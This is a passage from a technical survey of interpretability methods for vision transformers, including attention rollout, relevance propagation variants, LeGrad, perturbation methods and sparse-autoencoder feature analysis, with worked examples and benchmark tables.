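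Averaging over heads causes a similar problem, because a head that contributes nothing useful counts as much as one that supplies the class information. The unhelpful heads often put their attention weight on high-norm tokens, and rollout carries this weight through every layer.

These weaknesses may explain why rollout is not reliably better than the simple map that it was meant to improve. Bousselham and colleagues measured how well models kept their accuracy while pixels disappeared in order of importance, starting with the least important. Higher scores are better:

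| Model | Raw attention | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 45.6 | 53.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 47.0 | 44.4 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 47.1 | 40.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 54.4 | 49.4 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 56.6 | 38.4 |

Rollout did clearly better than raw attention on the model trained with ImageNet labels but worse on all four OpenCLIP models. (The 53.1 is raw attention's score in the text of the paper's supplement but rollout's in its table.) Attention sinks in OpenCLIP could explain the difference, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. Which method does better also depends on the test. At locating objects in OpenImagesV7, rollout scored 8.8 mIoU on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and raw attention scored 0.9.

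Some architectures don't fit the rollout formula. Swin merges tokens between stages, so its attention matrices have different sizes and cannot be multiplied without adding a matrix for each merging step. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses rollout for a ViT but not for Swin-Tiny.

### Weighting attention by its effect on the class

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, adds the class information that rollout lacks. Their method keeps rollout's chain of matrices but adjusts the attention weights for one class. The adjustment combines the gradient of the class score with a quantity called relevance.

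Relevance comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method that predates transformers. LRP divides the class score among the inputs of the last layer, then divides each share among the inputs of the layer before, and so on down to the image. The shares, called relevance, must add up to the class score in every layer, a rule known as conservation. Suppose a neuron has inputs 3 and 4 and weights 2 and −1. The inputs contribute 6 and −4, so the output is 2. If the neuron's relevance is also 2, the basic rule assigns 6 to the first input and −4 to the second, which add up to 2.

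The shares can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 6 and −5.9 give an output of 0.1, so dividing a relevance of 2 in the same proportions gives shares of 120 and −118. Chefer and colleagues point out that residual connections often produce such cancellations, so they count only the positive contributions in linear layers and rescale the shares wherever the model adds or multiplies two sets of activations.

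To explain a class, the method takes these steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight, written ∇A.
2. Propagate relevance from the class score back to each attention weight, which gives R.
3. Multiply the two entry by entry, set negative results to zero and average over the heads.
4. Add the identity matrix for the residual connection.
5. Multiply the resulting matrices of all layers, as in rollout, and use the [CLS] row.

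The matrix for one layer is therefore

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

where ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry and ⁺ for setting negative values to zero.

The dog and frisbee example shows why the gradient makes the map class-specific. The gradient of the "dog" score with respect to a patch's attention weight is how much the patch adds to that score per unit of attention, which is 0.1 for the grass, 4 for the dog and −2 for the frisbee. With the attention weights themselves in place of R, the grass, dog and frisbee patches score 0.06, 0.8 and 0 for "dog" and 0.06, 0 and 0.5 for "frisbee", so the grass is now dark in both maps.

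This simplified version is close to another method the same researchers published in 2021, which drops relevance and uses (∇A ⊙ A)⁺. Bousselham and colleagues tested both on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet and found them nearly equal. When they removed pixels starting with the least important, the relevance version scored 55.1 and the simpler one 55.7.

The original paper's main results are for a ViT-B. Segmentation measures agreement with outlined objects, in mIoU. The last two columns show the model's accuracy as pixels are removed, starting with the least important (higher is better) or the most important (lower is better).

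| Method | Segmentation | Least important first | Most important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 46.4 | 45.6 | 24.0 |
| Rollout | 55.4 | 53.1 | 20.1 |
| Grad-CAM on attention weights | 40.8 | 41.5 | 34.1 |
| LRP down to the pixels | 32.9 | 43.5 | 41.9 |
| Partial LRP | 57.9 | 50.5 | 19.6 |
| Chefer's method | 62.0 | 54.2 | 17.0 |

Partial LRP follows *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which used LRP only to measure the relevance of attention heads in translation models and so did not propagate relevance all the way back to the input. In the image test, partial LRP uses only the last layer.

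Chefer's method scored best in every column, but it beat rollout by only about one point when the least important pixels were removed. The methods differed most clearly on photographs with two objects of different classes. Chefer's method highlighted whichever object the user asked about, while raw attention, rollout and the LRP variants gave nearly the same map for both classes. Grad-CAM's maps also changed with the class, but the researchers found them unconvincing.

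In their ablations, using the last layer alone lowered the segmentation score only from 62.0 to 59.9, which is still better than rollout through all the layers. Using only a layer near the input lowered it to 39.1. Replacing the gradient with the attention weights also gave 59.9. Most of the improvement therefore comes from adjusting the weights in the last layer, and tracing them through the network adds about two points.

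The method sets negative values to zero, which hides any evidence against the class, such as the frisbee's effect on "dog". It also multiplies relevance by the gradient, and since the two are already related, the product is roughly a squared relevance, which can exaggerate differences between the patches' contributions.

### Relevance propagation with rules for attention

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) made this criticism in *AttnLRP* and returned to plain LRP. They argue that relevance can propagate to the input without rollout if each operation in a transformer has a suitable rule. Earlier versions reused rules meant for other kinds of layer.

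Attention multiplies a weight by a value, and both vary with the image. AttnLRP splits the relevance of the product equally between them. For example, if a weight of 0.2 and a value of 4 have a combined relevance of 0.8, each receives 0.4. The value's share goes to the content of the token that supplied it, while the weight's share goes back through the query and key to whatever made one token attend to the other.

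*The softmax.* Let xᵢ be a similarity score before the softmax, sᵢ the attention weight that results from it and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight. The relevance of the similarity score is

xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

A softmax over N scores of zero still gives each token a weight of 1/N, so part of its output doesn't come from any score. AttnLRP lets a constant term absorb that part. Some earlier versions instead assigned that part to the scores, which can give relevance to a score of zero and make the next step divide by a number close to zero.

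Approximating layer normalisation by a linear function at the current activations would lose about 99% of the relevance to a constant term. AttnLRP instead passes relevance through the division unchanged.

Vision transformers need one more change, because the cancellations described above make their maps noisy. For linear layers outside attention, Achtibat and colleagues use an existing variant called the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. This is its effect on the earlier examples, with a relevance of 2 and γ = 1:

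| Contributions | Output | Basic rule | γ-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and −4 | 2 | 6 and −4 | 3 and −1 |
| 6 and −5.9 | 0.1 | 120 and −118 | 3.9 and −1.9 |

The shares still add up to 2 but remain moderate. Unlike Chefer's method, the rule also keeps negative evidence.

To compare methods, the researchers masked parts of ImageNet photographs, once from the most relevant downwards and once from the least relevant upwards, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. A random order scores about 0. The results for a ViT-B/16 were:

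| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on attention weights | 0.27 |
| Rollout | 1.31 |
| Chefer's second method | 2.60 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| LRP with constant attention weights, basic rule | 2.53 |
| LRP with constant attention weights, γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 |

KernelSHAP estimates the importance of image regions from 2,000 altered copies of the image, but AttnLRP scored higher with a single backward pass. The rows with constant attention weights use a 2022 version of LRP that sends relevance only through the values, not through the queries and keys.

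The new attention rules account for very little of this result. Changing the rule for linear layers raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the rest of AttnLRP added 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is minimal for standard vision models and suggest skipping the softmax when speed matters. The attention rules made a larger difference in language models. For images, the practical advice is to control the noise, but users must tune γ to the model and the dataset.

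The LRP score of 32.9 for segmentation in Chefer's comparison therefore says little about AttnLRP, which uses different rules.

### Relevance for position embeddings

AttnLRP ends at the patch embeddings, but the first layer of a ViT receives the sum of a patch embedding E and a position embedding P. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, observe that the share belonging to P then disappears, so the remaining relevance no longer adds up to the class score. Their correction, PA-LRP, keeps it. If R is the relevance of one channel of the sum, the position embedding receives

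P · R / (P + E)

and the patch embedding receives E · R / (P + E). With E = 3, P = 1 and R = 2, the patch gets 1.5 and the position 0.5. The heatmap adds the two for each patch. Many newer models rotate the queries and keys to encode position instead of adding a vector at the input, and PA-LRP has a corresponding rule that collects positional relevance in every layer.

The researchers compared it with AttnLRP on three sizes of DeiT. In each cell, the first number is for AttnLRP and the second for PA-LRP:

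| Model | Segmentation (mIoU) | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | 50.1 / 51.4 | 52.2 / 55.0 | 10.8 / 9.9 |
| DeiT-Small | 50.0 / 51.7 | 50.7 / 53.5 | 10.5 / 9.1 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 52.9 / 55.9 | 43.8 / 50.1 | 2.8 / 3.6 |

The removal tests here use the model's predicted class. When the same tests use the correct class instead, PA-LRP does worse than AttnLRP, by at most 1.2 points, in three of the six comparisons that remove the most important pixels first. PA-LRP is therefore better at finding unimportant pixels than at finding the most important ones.

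In the example images, maps made from positional relevance alone were about as good as AttnLRP's and covered the objects more evenly. Bakish and colleagues suggest that position captures structure and broader regions. But a position embedding is the same for every image, so a patch can be bright because the model used the fact that something was there, rather than what the pixels showed. The positional map is also not independent evidence, since both shares come from the same relevance R.

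The argument from conservation is also limited because PA-LRP keeps only positive relevance when it draws the map. With E = 3, P = −2 and R = 1, the patch gets 3 and the position gets −2, which add up to 1 as conservation requires. Dropping the negative share leaves 3, so the brightness of the finished map no longer adds up to the class score. The measured improvement is still valid, but conservation alone does not explain it.

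### LeGrad

Propagating relevance requires special rules for every operation in the model. LeGrad, which Bousselham and colleagues developed, needs only ordinary gradients with respect to the attention weights. The method goes through the layers one at a time:

1. Average all tokens that leave layer l, including [CLS], and apply the model's classifier to the average. This gives a class score s for that layer.
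2. Calculate the gradient of s with respect to every attention weight in the layer, and set negative gradients to zero.
3. For each patch, average the gradients over all heads and over all tokens that could attend to it.

The heatmap is the average of these maps over all layers. For a model that compares images with text, such as CLIP, the image's similarity to a phrase like "a photo of a dog" replaces the class score.

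LeGrad uses the gradient itself as the score, whereas Chefer's method multiplies it by relevance or attention. Within one head, the gradient with respect to an attention weight depends on the value that the weight would carry, not on how large the weight is. Take the earlier high-norm token that drew 31.5% of the attention, and suppose its value hardly affects the class. For simplicity, consider only the attention from [CLS]:

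| Patch | Attention weight | Gradient | Weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.6% | 2 | 0.032 |
| High-norm token | 31.5% | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| Second object patch, almost ignored | 0.1% | 2 | 0.002 |

Multiplying by attention makes the high-norm token as bright as the object. LeGrad makes it only a twentieth as bright, which agrees with the researchers' observation that attention-weighted methods produced bright spots in the background and LeGrad did not. However, LeGrad also shows the second object patch at full brightness, although that patch contributed almost nothing to [CLS]. The gradient measures how the output would change if the model attended more to a patch. This is useful for finding an object, but it only indirectly explains what the model used.

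The layer scores raise a similar question. A [CLS] model never applies its classifier to the average of its tokens, let alone to tokens from the middle of the network. LeGrad's map for layer 6 therefore explains a prediction that the model does not make. The practice does improve results, as an ablation on OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 shows:

| Version | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) |
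|---|---|---|
| Final score only, all gradients | 47.8 | 20.8 |
| Final score only, positive gradients | 49.3 | 20.0 |
| Score for each layer, all gradients | 52.0 | 16.8 |
| Score for each layer, positive gradients | 54.5 | 15.2 |

Scoring each layer separately brought the larger gain. The number of useful layers grew with model size. In the test that removes the least important pixels first, ViT-B/16 scored best with few layers, while the L and H sizes benefited from more. The most influential layers were usually near the end of the network, but they differed even between models of the same architecture.

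LeGrad's lead varies widely between tests. In the OpenImagesV7 localisation test with OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, it scored about eight times as high as Chefer's second method. On the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, LeGrad scored 56.4 and Chefer's second method 55.7 when the least important pixels were removed first, and 14.1 and 16.8 when the most important were removed first. TextSpan, which divides CLIP's output into contributions from individual patches and compares them with a text, was about level with LeGrad in the removal tests on all four OpenCLIP sizes, but scored only 9.4 on OpenImagesV7 with ViT-B/16. The large gaps in localisation scores therefore do not mean that LeGrad is several times better at finding what a model relies on.

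LeGrad is also fast, processing 96 images per second on a ViT-B/16, compared with 21 for Chefer's second method and 4 for an older form of LRP. It works with models that pool their final tokens through attention, such as SigLIP, by taking gradients with respect to the pooling weights. On these models, however, every method tested highlighted the same background regions whatever the prompt, so gradients alone evidently do not remove all such artifacts. The researchers also made a map for the empty phrase "a photo of" and blacked out the places where it exceeded 0.8.

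### Removing parts of the input

Perturbation methods remove parts of an image, run the model again and record how the class score changes. They need no rules for attention and make no assumptions about what happens inside the network, but their results depend on what replaces the removed parts, and they require many runs.

Testing every combination of 196 patches is impossible, so the choice of masks matters. ViT-CX, which Xie, Li and colleagues published in 2023, builds its masks from the model's patch embeddings and does not use the attention weights. It treats each embedding channel as a map over the patch grid, groups similar maps and scales them up into masks for the photograph, so each mask tends to cover patches that the model represents in a similar way. It then measures the class score for each masked image and credits each pixel according to the scores of the images in which it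 stayed visible.

Masking a patch with grey pixels leaves its token in the attention computation, so the model may treat the grey square as an object or as evidence for another class. Transformer Input Sampling, also from 2023, instead leaves out the tokens of the missing patches, which is possible because self-attention accepts any number of tokens. This method needs no replacement colour, and the remaining tokens keep their position embeddings. A standard convolutional network cannot do this because it needs a complete grid. Dropping tokens is still not a perfectly neutral test, since a model trained only on 196-patch images may react to the shorter sequence.

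A third option is to leave the input unchanged and weaken its influence inside the model. *AtMan* (2023) reduces the attention from other tokens to one token and measures how the output changes. For images, it also suppresses tokens similar to that token, because a neighbouring patch could otherwise supply the same information. In the ViT-B/16 comparison by Achtibat and colleagues, AtMan scored 0.70, below rollout and far below KernelSHAP's 4.71. Intervening on the model can still produce an unfaithful map if the intervention doesn't remove the information cleanly.

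### Which methods assume that tokens stay local?

All these methods draw their results on the patch grid. Some score the input patches themselves, so they use the grid only for display. Others score tokens deep inside the network and place each score at the token's original patch. Their maps are accurate only if the token still mainly represents that patch.

| Method | What receives the score | Where locality matters |
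|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Tokens entering the last layer | Inside the network |
| Rollout | Input tokens | Only for drawing |
| Chefer's methods | Input tokens, in principle | Depends on the size of the weights |
| AttnLRP and PA-LRP | Input patches or pixels | Only for drawing |
| LeGrad | Tokens entering every layer | Inside the network |
| ViT-CX | Regions of the image | For choosing the masks |
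| Transformer Input Sampling | Input tokens | Only for drawing |

Suppose a grass patch's token takes most of its content from a dog patch in an early layer, and [CLS] later gets the information about the dog from the grass token. Raw attention and LeGrad's maps for the later layers highlight the grass patch. Rollout passes part of the credit back to the dog patch, but it gives the residual connection a fixed weight of one half, which leaves too much credit on the grass. AttnLRP divides the credit according to the values passed through the network.

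Chefer's methods fall between these cases for a mathematical reason. Multiplying the matrices of two layers gives

(I + B₂)(I + B₁) = I + B₂ + B₁ + B₂B₁

where B₁ and B₂ are the class-adjusted attention weights. Only the last term follows information that passed through another token. If the rows of B₁ and B₂ add up to 0.01, this term adds at most 0.0001 to a row, compared with 0.01 from each layer directly. The result is then almost a plain sum of the layers' maps, which assumes locality just as LeGrad does. Rollout avoids this because its attention rows always have half the total weight. A user of Chefer's methods can check the size of B before assuming that the map traces information back to its source.

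ViT-CX relies on locality in a less risky way. If its patch embeddings no longer correspond to their locations in the image, the masks will cover poorly chosen regions and the map will be less precise. But each score still comes from running the model on that part of the photograph, so the grass cannot receive credit for content that only the dog patch supplied unless the two share a mask.

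## What can be learned from the features inside tokens without naming concepts first?

An attribution map shows which parts of an image mattered, and a concept map requires someone to choose a concept first. Neither would reveal a property that the model uses but nobody thought to test. To find such properties, researchers start from the model's activations and then work out what they respond to.

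### One unit at a time

In convolutional networks, researchers often examined single channels. Feature visualisation, for example, starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to make one unit as active as possible. Ghiasi and colleagues adapted it to ViTs by maximising

L = Σ_p f_p(x)

where f_p(x) is the unit's activation at patch p of image x. They also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels and optimised several altered copies of the image at once, which gave clearer pictures. Because the sum covers all patches, the finished picture shows what the unit responds to but not where.

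The method failed on the keys, queries and values, producing fine-grained noise that looked much the same for early and deep layers. It worked on the intermediate activations of the feed-forward layers, where the pictures progressed from edges and textures in early layers to whole objects in late ones. This result held across 38 models, including DeiT and Swin. In CLIP, some units responded to abstract themes; one in layer 10 responded to images related to death.

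Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the difference to width. Keys, queries and values have 768 numbers per token in a ViT-B/16, so each number has to take part in representing many things, while the feed-forward layer has 3,072. The architecture suggests another possible reason. If R is a rotation matrix, multiplying a head's queries and keys by it leaves the attention scores unchanged:

(QR)(KR)ᵀ = QRRᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ

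Training is therefore unlikely to align a visual pattern with a single key channel. The same is true of the values, because the matrix that follows them can undo a rotation. The feed-forward layer, however, applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, so a rotation there would change the result. Single units in that layer can therefore acquire meanings. If this is the main reason keys are hard to visualise, making them wider would not help.

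Another approach is to label each unit with a word. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) does this for the 768 feed-forward outputs in each of the 12 layers of four ViTs (DINOv2, CLIP, MAE and one trained on labels). Its tool, CLIP-Dissect, records how strongly each unit responds to 113,305 images, then uses CLIP to find which of 20,000 common English words best fits the images with the strongest responses. It lowers the scores of words that fit most images.

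The researchers kept only labels that scored above the average for their layer, which left about 310 to 330 units per layer. In the first layer, most of these labels were colours, and 19 units of the label-trained ViT were labelled "green". Textures were common in the middle layers, and objects and living things were common in the late layers. The number of different labels roughly doubled from early to late layers. In MAE, almost half of the middle-layer units were labelled as textures or materials, and in CLIP, about a quarter of the late units were labelled as activities such as golf or cooking.

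ResNet-50 showed the same general progression, although it had more texture units and fewer object units in the middle layers. Small receptive fields encourage this order in a convolutional network, but all four ViTs developed a similar order through training.

The labels cover fewer than half of the units. The cutoff depends on each layer's average, so the study cannot show whether some layers are easier to label than others. Because CLIP-Dissect matches words to whole images, a label such as "elephant" does not show which tokens respond to the elephant.

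### How a sparse autoencoder works on tokens

Many units have no simple label because they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more properties than they have channels by giving each property a direction that combines many channels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover these directions by representing each token as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

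Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used a standard version with 24,576 features for tokens of width 768. For a token x, the encoder calculates the activations of all features:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The decoder then rebuilds the token:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The matrices W and the bias vectors b are learned. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

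‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ fₖ(x)

The squared error keeps the rebuilt token close to the original. The second term penalises activations, so most of them become zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Other versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

Suppose tokens have two channels and the dictionary has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder use the same directions, with a bias of −0.5 for each feature and b_dec = 0. Four patch tokens and [CLS] then give these activations:

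| Token | Content | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (3, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | (0.2, 2.5) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | (1.5, 1.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | (0.3, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [CLS] | (−3, −4) | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

The decoder rebuilds the top left token as 2.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0), which leaves an error of (0.5, 0.5). With λ = 0.1, the loss for this token is 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.75.

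Arranging the patch tokens back on their grid turns each column of activations into a map of one feature. The map for feature 1 is brightest at the top left, and the map for feature 2 is brightest at the top right. Each is a concept map with a learned direction and cutoff, but someone has to look at the images in which the feature is active to name the concept.

The SAE processes each token separately, so its only information about the token's neighbours or place in the grid is what the token itself contains. The map therefore accurately records which tokens contain the feature, but it does not show whether that content came from the patches at those positions. Because a feature's direction is the same at every position, spatial norms cannot show whether the feature favours part of the grid.

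### Feature footprints

A feature's preference for certain positions shows up in its activations. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a DINOv2-Base with four registers, using an SAE with 32,000 features trained on tokens from 1.4 million ImageNet images. The SAE allowed about 8 active features per token, and its reconstructions explained more than 88% of the variance in the original tokens.

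The model has 261 tokens: 256 patches, four registers and [CLS]. A feature's footprint is the distribution of its activation over these 261 positions across all images. Fel and colleagues summarise it by its entropy. If pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A low value means that the feature is active at only a few positions:

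| Feature equally active on | Positions | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 261 | 8.03 |
| The left half of the grid | 128 | 7 |
| The bottom row | 16 | 4 |
| The registers | 4 | 2 |
| [CLS] | 1 | 0 |

A feature restricted to the left half of the grid has an entropy only about one bit below the maximum. Entropy alone can miss a broad positional bias like this, so the average map is worth checking too.

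Most features in DINOv2 had high entropy and no strong preference for any position. Some of the others were active only in certain areas of the grid, such as the left or the bottom. Three features that encode left, right and bottom were active throughout the dataset, which is unusual in a dictionary designed so that each feature is rarely active. Kim and colleagues also found position features in a ViT trained with labels. These responded to particular rows, columns or single patches in the early layers, and to more diffuse areas in deeper layers.

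One feature was active in every image, but only on [CLS], and Fel and colleagues suggest that it identifies that token. Hundreds of other features were active only on registers and responded to properties of the whole photograph, such as lighting, motion blur, reflections in water, lens distortion and artistic style.

A register-only feature has a blank patch map in every image, just as feature 3 in the example has a blank map although it is active on [CLS]. A user who looks only at patch maps would conclude that the feature is never used, and could miss evidence that a classifier relies on motion blur. The simplest remedy is to print the activations on [CLS] and the registers next to the map, which adds five numbers for this model.

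Footprints are the closest counterpart to spatial norms for these features, but they depend on the images. Photographs usually show their subject in the middle, so a "dog" feature can have a central footprint even if it would respond equally to a dog in the corner. Recomputing the footprint on shifted copies of the photographs would help to show whether the central footprint comes from the feature or from the photographs.

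### Active in one place, caused by another

Some features activate on tokens outside the object that triggers them. Fel and colleagues used a linear classifier on the tokens to rank features by their average contribution to each ImageNet class. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three was what they call an "Elsewhere" feature, which was active on many tokens around the animal but not on the animal. When they masked the animal, the activation in the background disappeared.

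A heatmap of an Elsewhere feature would suggest that the model recognises a rabbit by the grass, although the activation depends on the rabbit. Fel and colleagues interpret the feature as a kind of logical statement that the object is in the image but not at this token. A simpler explanation is also possible. Attention may spread information about the rabbit to the background, as Shi and colleagues found in other ViTs, while tokens on the rabbit may have so many stronger features that the limit on active features excludes this one. Raising the limit would show whether the feature remains inactive on the rabbit.

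Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, checked how common misplaced features are. They trained an SAE for each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14 and used attribution methods, including AttnLRP, to trace a feature's activation back to the input patches that produced it. In one image, a feature they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the activation came from spilled pills elsewhere. The feature was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

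Han and colleagues examined the first 100 features in every layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match the content that caused them to activate. Before layer 9, such features were rare, and all of them were active only on [CLS]. Their share peaked at about 14% in layer 22 of 24. Even there, most of the examined features were active near the content that caused them, which supports using feature maps as a starting point. The count relies on subjective judgements about one model, and the researchers consider an automatic criterion necessary.

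They also tested the traced patches directly by inserting patches into a blank image in order of importance and measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. Ordering patches by attribution worked much better than ordering them by the feature's own activation, and AttnLRP did best among the four attribution methods. As expected, the improvement was modest for features with well-placed maps.

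### Features that resist naming

A feature is useful for explanation only if someone can work out what it represents. Kim and colleagues had people rate 640 displays per layer without knowing whether each showed an SAE feature or an ordinary unit. In every layer, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the SAE features clearly easier to interpret than the ordinary units.

Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some responded to the narrow space between two objects or to the vanishing point of a scene, which people recognise only with effort. Other features were simple but depended on the patch grid. One in the first layer detected L-shaped corners, but only those within a single patch. Whole images alone would hardly reveal this. Kim and colleagues found that also showing the most active patch made features much easier to interpret.

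Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, obtained a less favourable result with an automatic test. They divided images into 4 × 4 squares and had a model describe each square in words. A language model then used the descriptions and a feature's activations for five images to guess what the feature represents, and used that guess to predict the feature's activation in each square of ten further images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the guess was useless.

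The tests covered DINOv2, a label-trained ViT and SigLIP, with three datasets and three kinds of SAE:

| Kind of SAE | Features active at once | Variance explained | Average score per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 50% | 93–99% | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | about 20% | 90–99% | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28 to 0.43 |

All 27 scores were below 0.5, although the SAEs reconstructed the tokens well, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that features are easy to name. But two of the three kinds of SAE were hardly sparse. In Fel and colleagues' dictionary, only about 8 of 32,000 features (0.025%) are active for a token. When half of a dictionary's features are active, training does little to make them represent separate properties. The sparsest kind also had the highest scores, so the low average is partly a result of how the researchers trained the SAEs.

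The test may also score features with misplaced maps too low. The description of a bare patch of floor would not mention pills, so the language model could not easily predict that "Despair" is active there, even if it had guessed the feature's meaning correctly. A feature can score low because it is meaningless, because the descriptions left out a visual detail, or because it is active away from its cause.

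Chiaburu and colleagues compared the automatic scores with those of 16 people. The two correlated moderately (0.62), but the comparison covers only 14 images and two features, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Shuffling the descriptions reduced the automatic score to about zero, which shows that it depends on the content of the squares. Other common measures of SAE quality did not correlate strongly with this score, so whether one dictionary is "more interpretable" than another may depend on the measure.

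### Editing a feature

Even a well-named feature may have no influence on the model's answer. SAEs allow a direct test of this influence because researchers can add each feature's direction to a token or subtract it. Stevens and colleagues encode the token, change one activation, decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error. In the example above, setting feature 1 to zero changes the rebuilt top left token from (2.5, 0) to (0, 0), and adding the error gives (0.5, 0.5). This equals the original token minus 2.5 × (1, 0), so the edit removes the feature and keeps what the SAE did not capture.

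Stevens and colleagues edited layer 11 of 12, so the patches could still affect [CLS] through one more attention step. In a photograph of a blue jay, they selected patches on the wing and found a feature that was active on blue feathers in other images. Reducing this feature changed CLIP's prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

Researchers trained a linear classifier to label each patch in DINOv2, then suppressed a "sand" feature in all patches of a beach scene. The classifier relabeled the sand as "earth, ground" and "water", while labels elsewhere hardly changed. This is good evidence that the feature affects the output in the right place, at least for this classifier and this image. But the researchers found most of their examples by hand through an interactive program, so they don't show how often such edits succeed. Comparing the edits with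 equally large changes in random directions would strengthen the evidence.

Kim and colleagues tested many features together. For each of 1,500 ImageNet images, they selected the features in every layer that contributed most to the class score and replaced all others with their typical values. The table shows how much of the score remained, averaged over selections of different sizes:

| What they kept | Label-trained ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
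|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected ordinary units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected SAE features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

A small set of features can account for most of a prediction, and SAE features do this much better than ordinary units. The method averages each feature over all tokens, which keeps the explanation short but removes information about location.

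In the label-trained ViT, removing the selected features in one layer reduced the activation of those selected in later layers by 54.5%, but the reduction with random features was 35.6%. The links between individual features are therefore less certain than the overall effect on the class score.

Edits can also help to establish what a feature means. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, point out that two features can be active on almost the same bird images, one for the presence of a pattern and the other for its density. They increase or reduce a feature and use a separate decoder to turn the edited tokens back into an image. The edit to a token h is

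h′ = h + (γ − 1) fₖ wₖ

where fₖ is the feature's activation, wₖ its direction and γ the factor by which the activation changes. They restrict the edit to the patches that account for 80% of the feature's activation.

To measure whether this helps, they gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half of the time. These are the results for DINOv3, in per cent:

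| Evidence | NABirds | CUB birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Images with high activation | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| High activation and edited images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| High and low activation | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Edited images improved the answers by one or two points on birds and cars but made them worse on ImageNet. Adding images with low activation helped more on every dataset and requires no decoder. Anyone labelling features can use this result by showing similar images in which the feature is inactive.

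The benchmark left out features with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so it contains few features of the "Elsewhere" kind. The decoder is a trained model, so it may add typical details that the edit did not cause.

### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

An SAE starts from random values, and Fel and colleagues report that ordinary SAEs trained again on the same model find inconsistent features. A feature's absence from one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Stevens and colleagues, for example, found CLIP features for Brazil and for accidents across photographs and cartoons, but no reliable equivalents in DINOv2. They conclude that CLIP gets these abstractions from learning with captions. The difference between the models may well be real, but another SAE trained on DINOv2 could find a feature that the first one missed. Training several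 SAEs per model, or training a linear classifier directly for "Brazil", would be a stronger test.

Fel and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring every feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which they represent by 128,000 cluster centres. They say this makes the dictionaries reproducible. Reproducible features are easier to study, but the constraint could also lead every run to the same inaccurate description.

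They raise a deeper doubt about whether sums of independent directions describe these models well. Each attention head outputs a weighted average, and the layer adds these averages together. A token could therefore be a sum of several mixtures, such as one that places it among animals and another that places it among colours. Each mixture must stay within the range of the items it averages, but the strength of an SAE feature has no upper limit. If this account is right, strongly amplifying a feature would create tokens that the model never produces, and the resulting change in the output would be hard to interpret.

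In support, Fel and colleagues found that mixtures of only 10 reference points could rebuild an image's tokens about as well as their SAE. They describe this as compatible evidence, not proof. The reference points are also specific to each image, so they don't give users a shared dictionary of features to compare between photographs.

### Splitting CLIP's output by head and position

CLIP offers a way to describe a model's components without training a dictionary, because it places images and texts in the same space. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt introduced this approach in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023). It relies on the residual connections, which make the final [CLS] token a sum of everything that the layers added to it. Within one head, the contribution of token i to [CLS] is

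cᵢ = aᵢ W zᵢ

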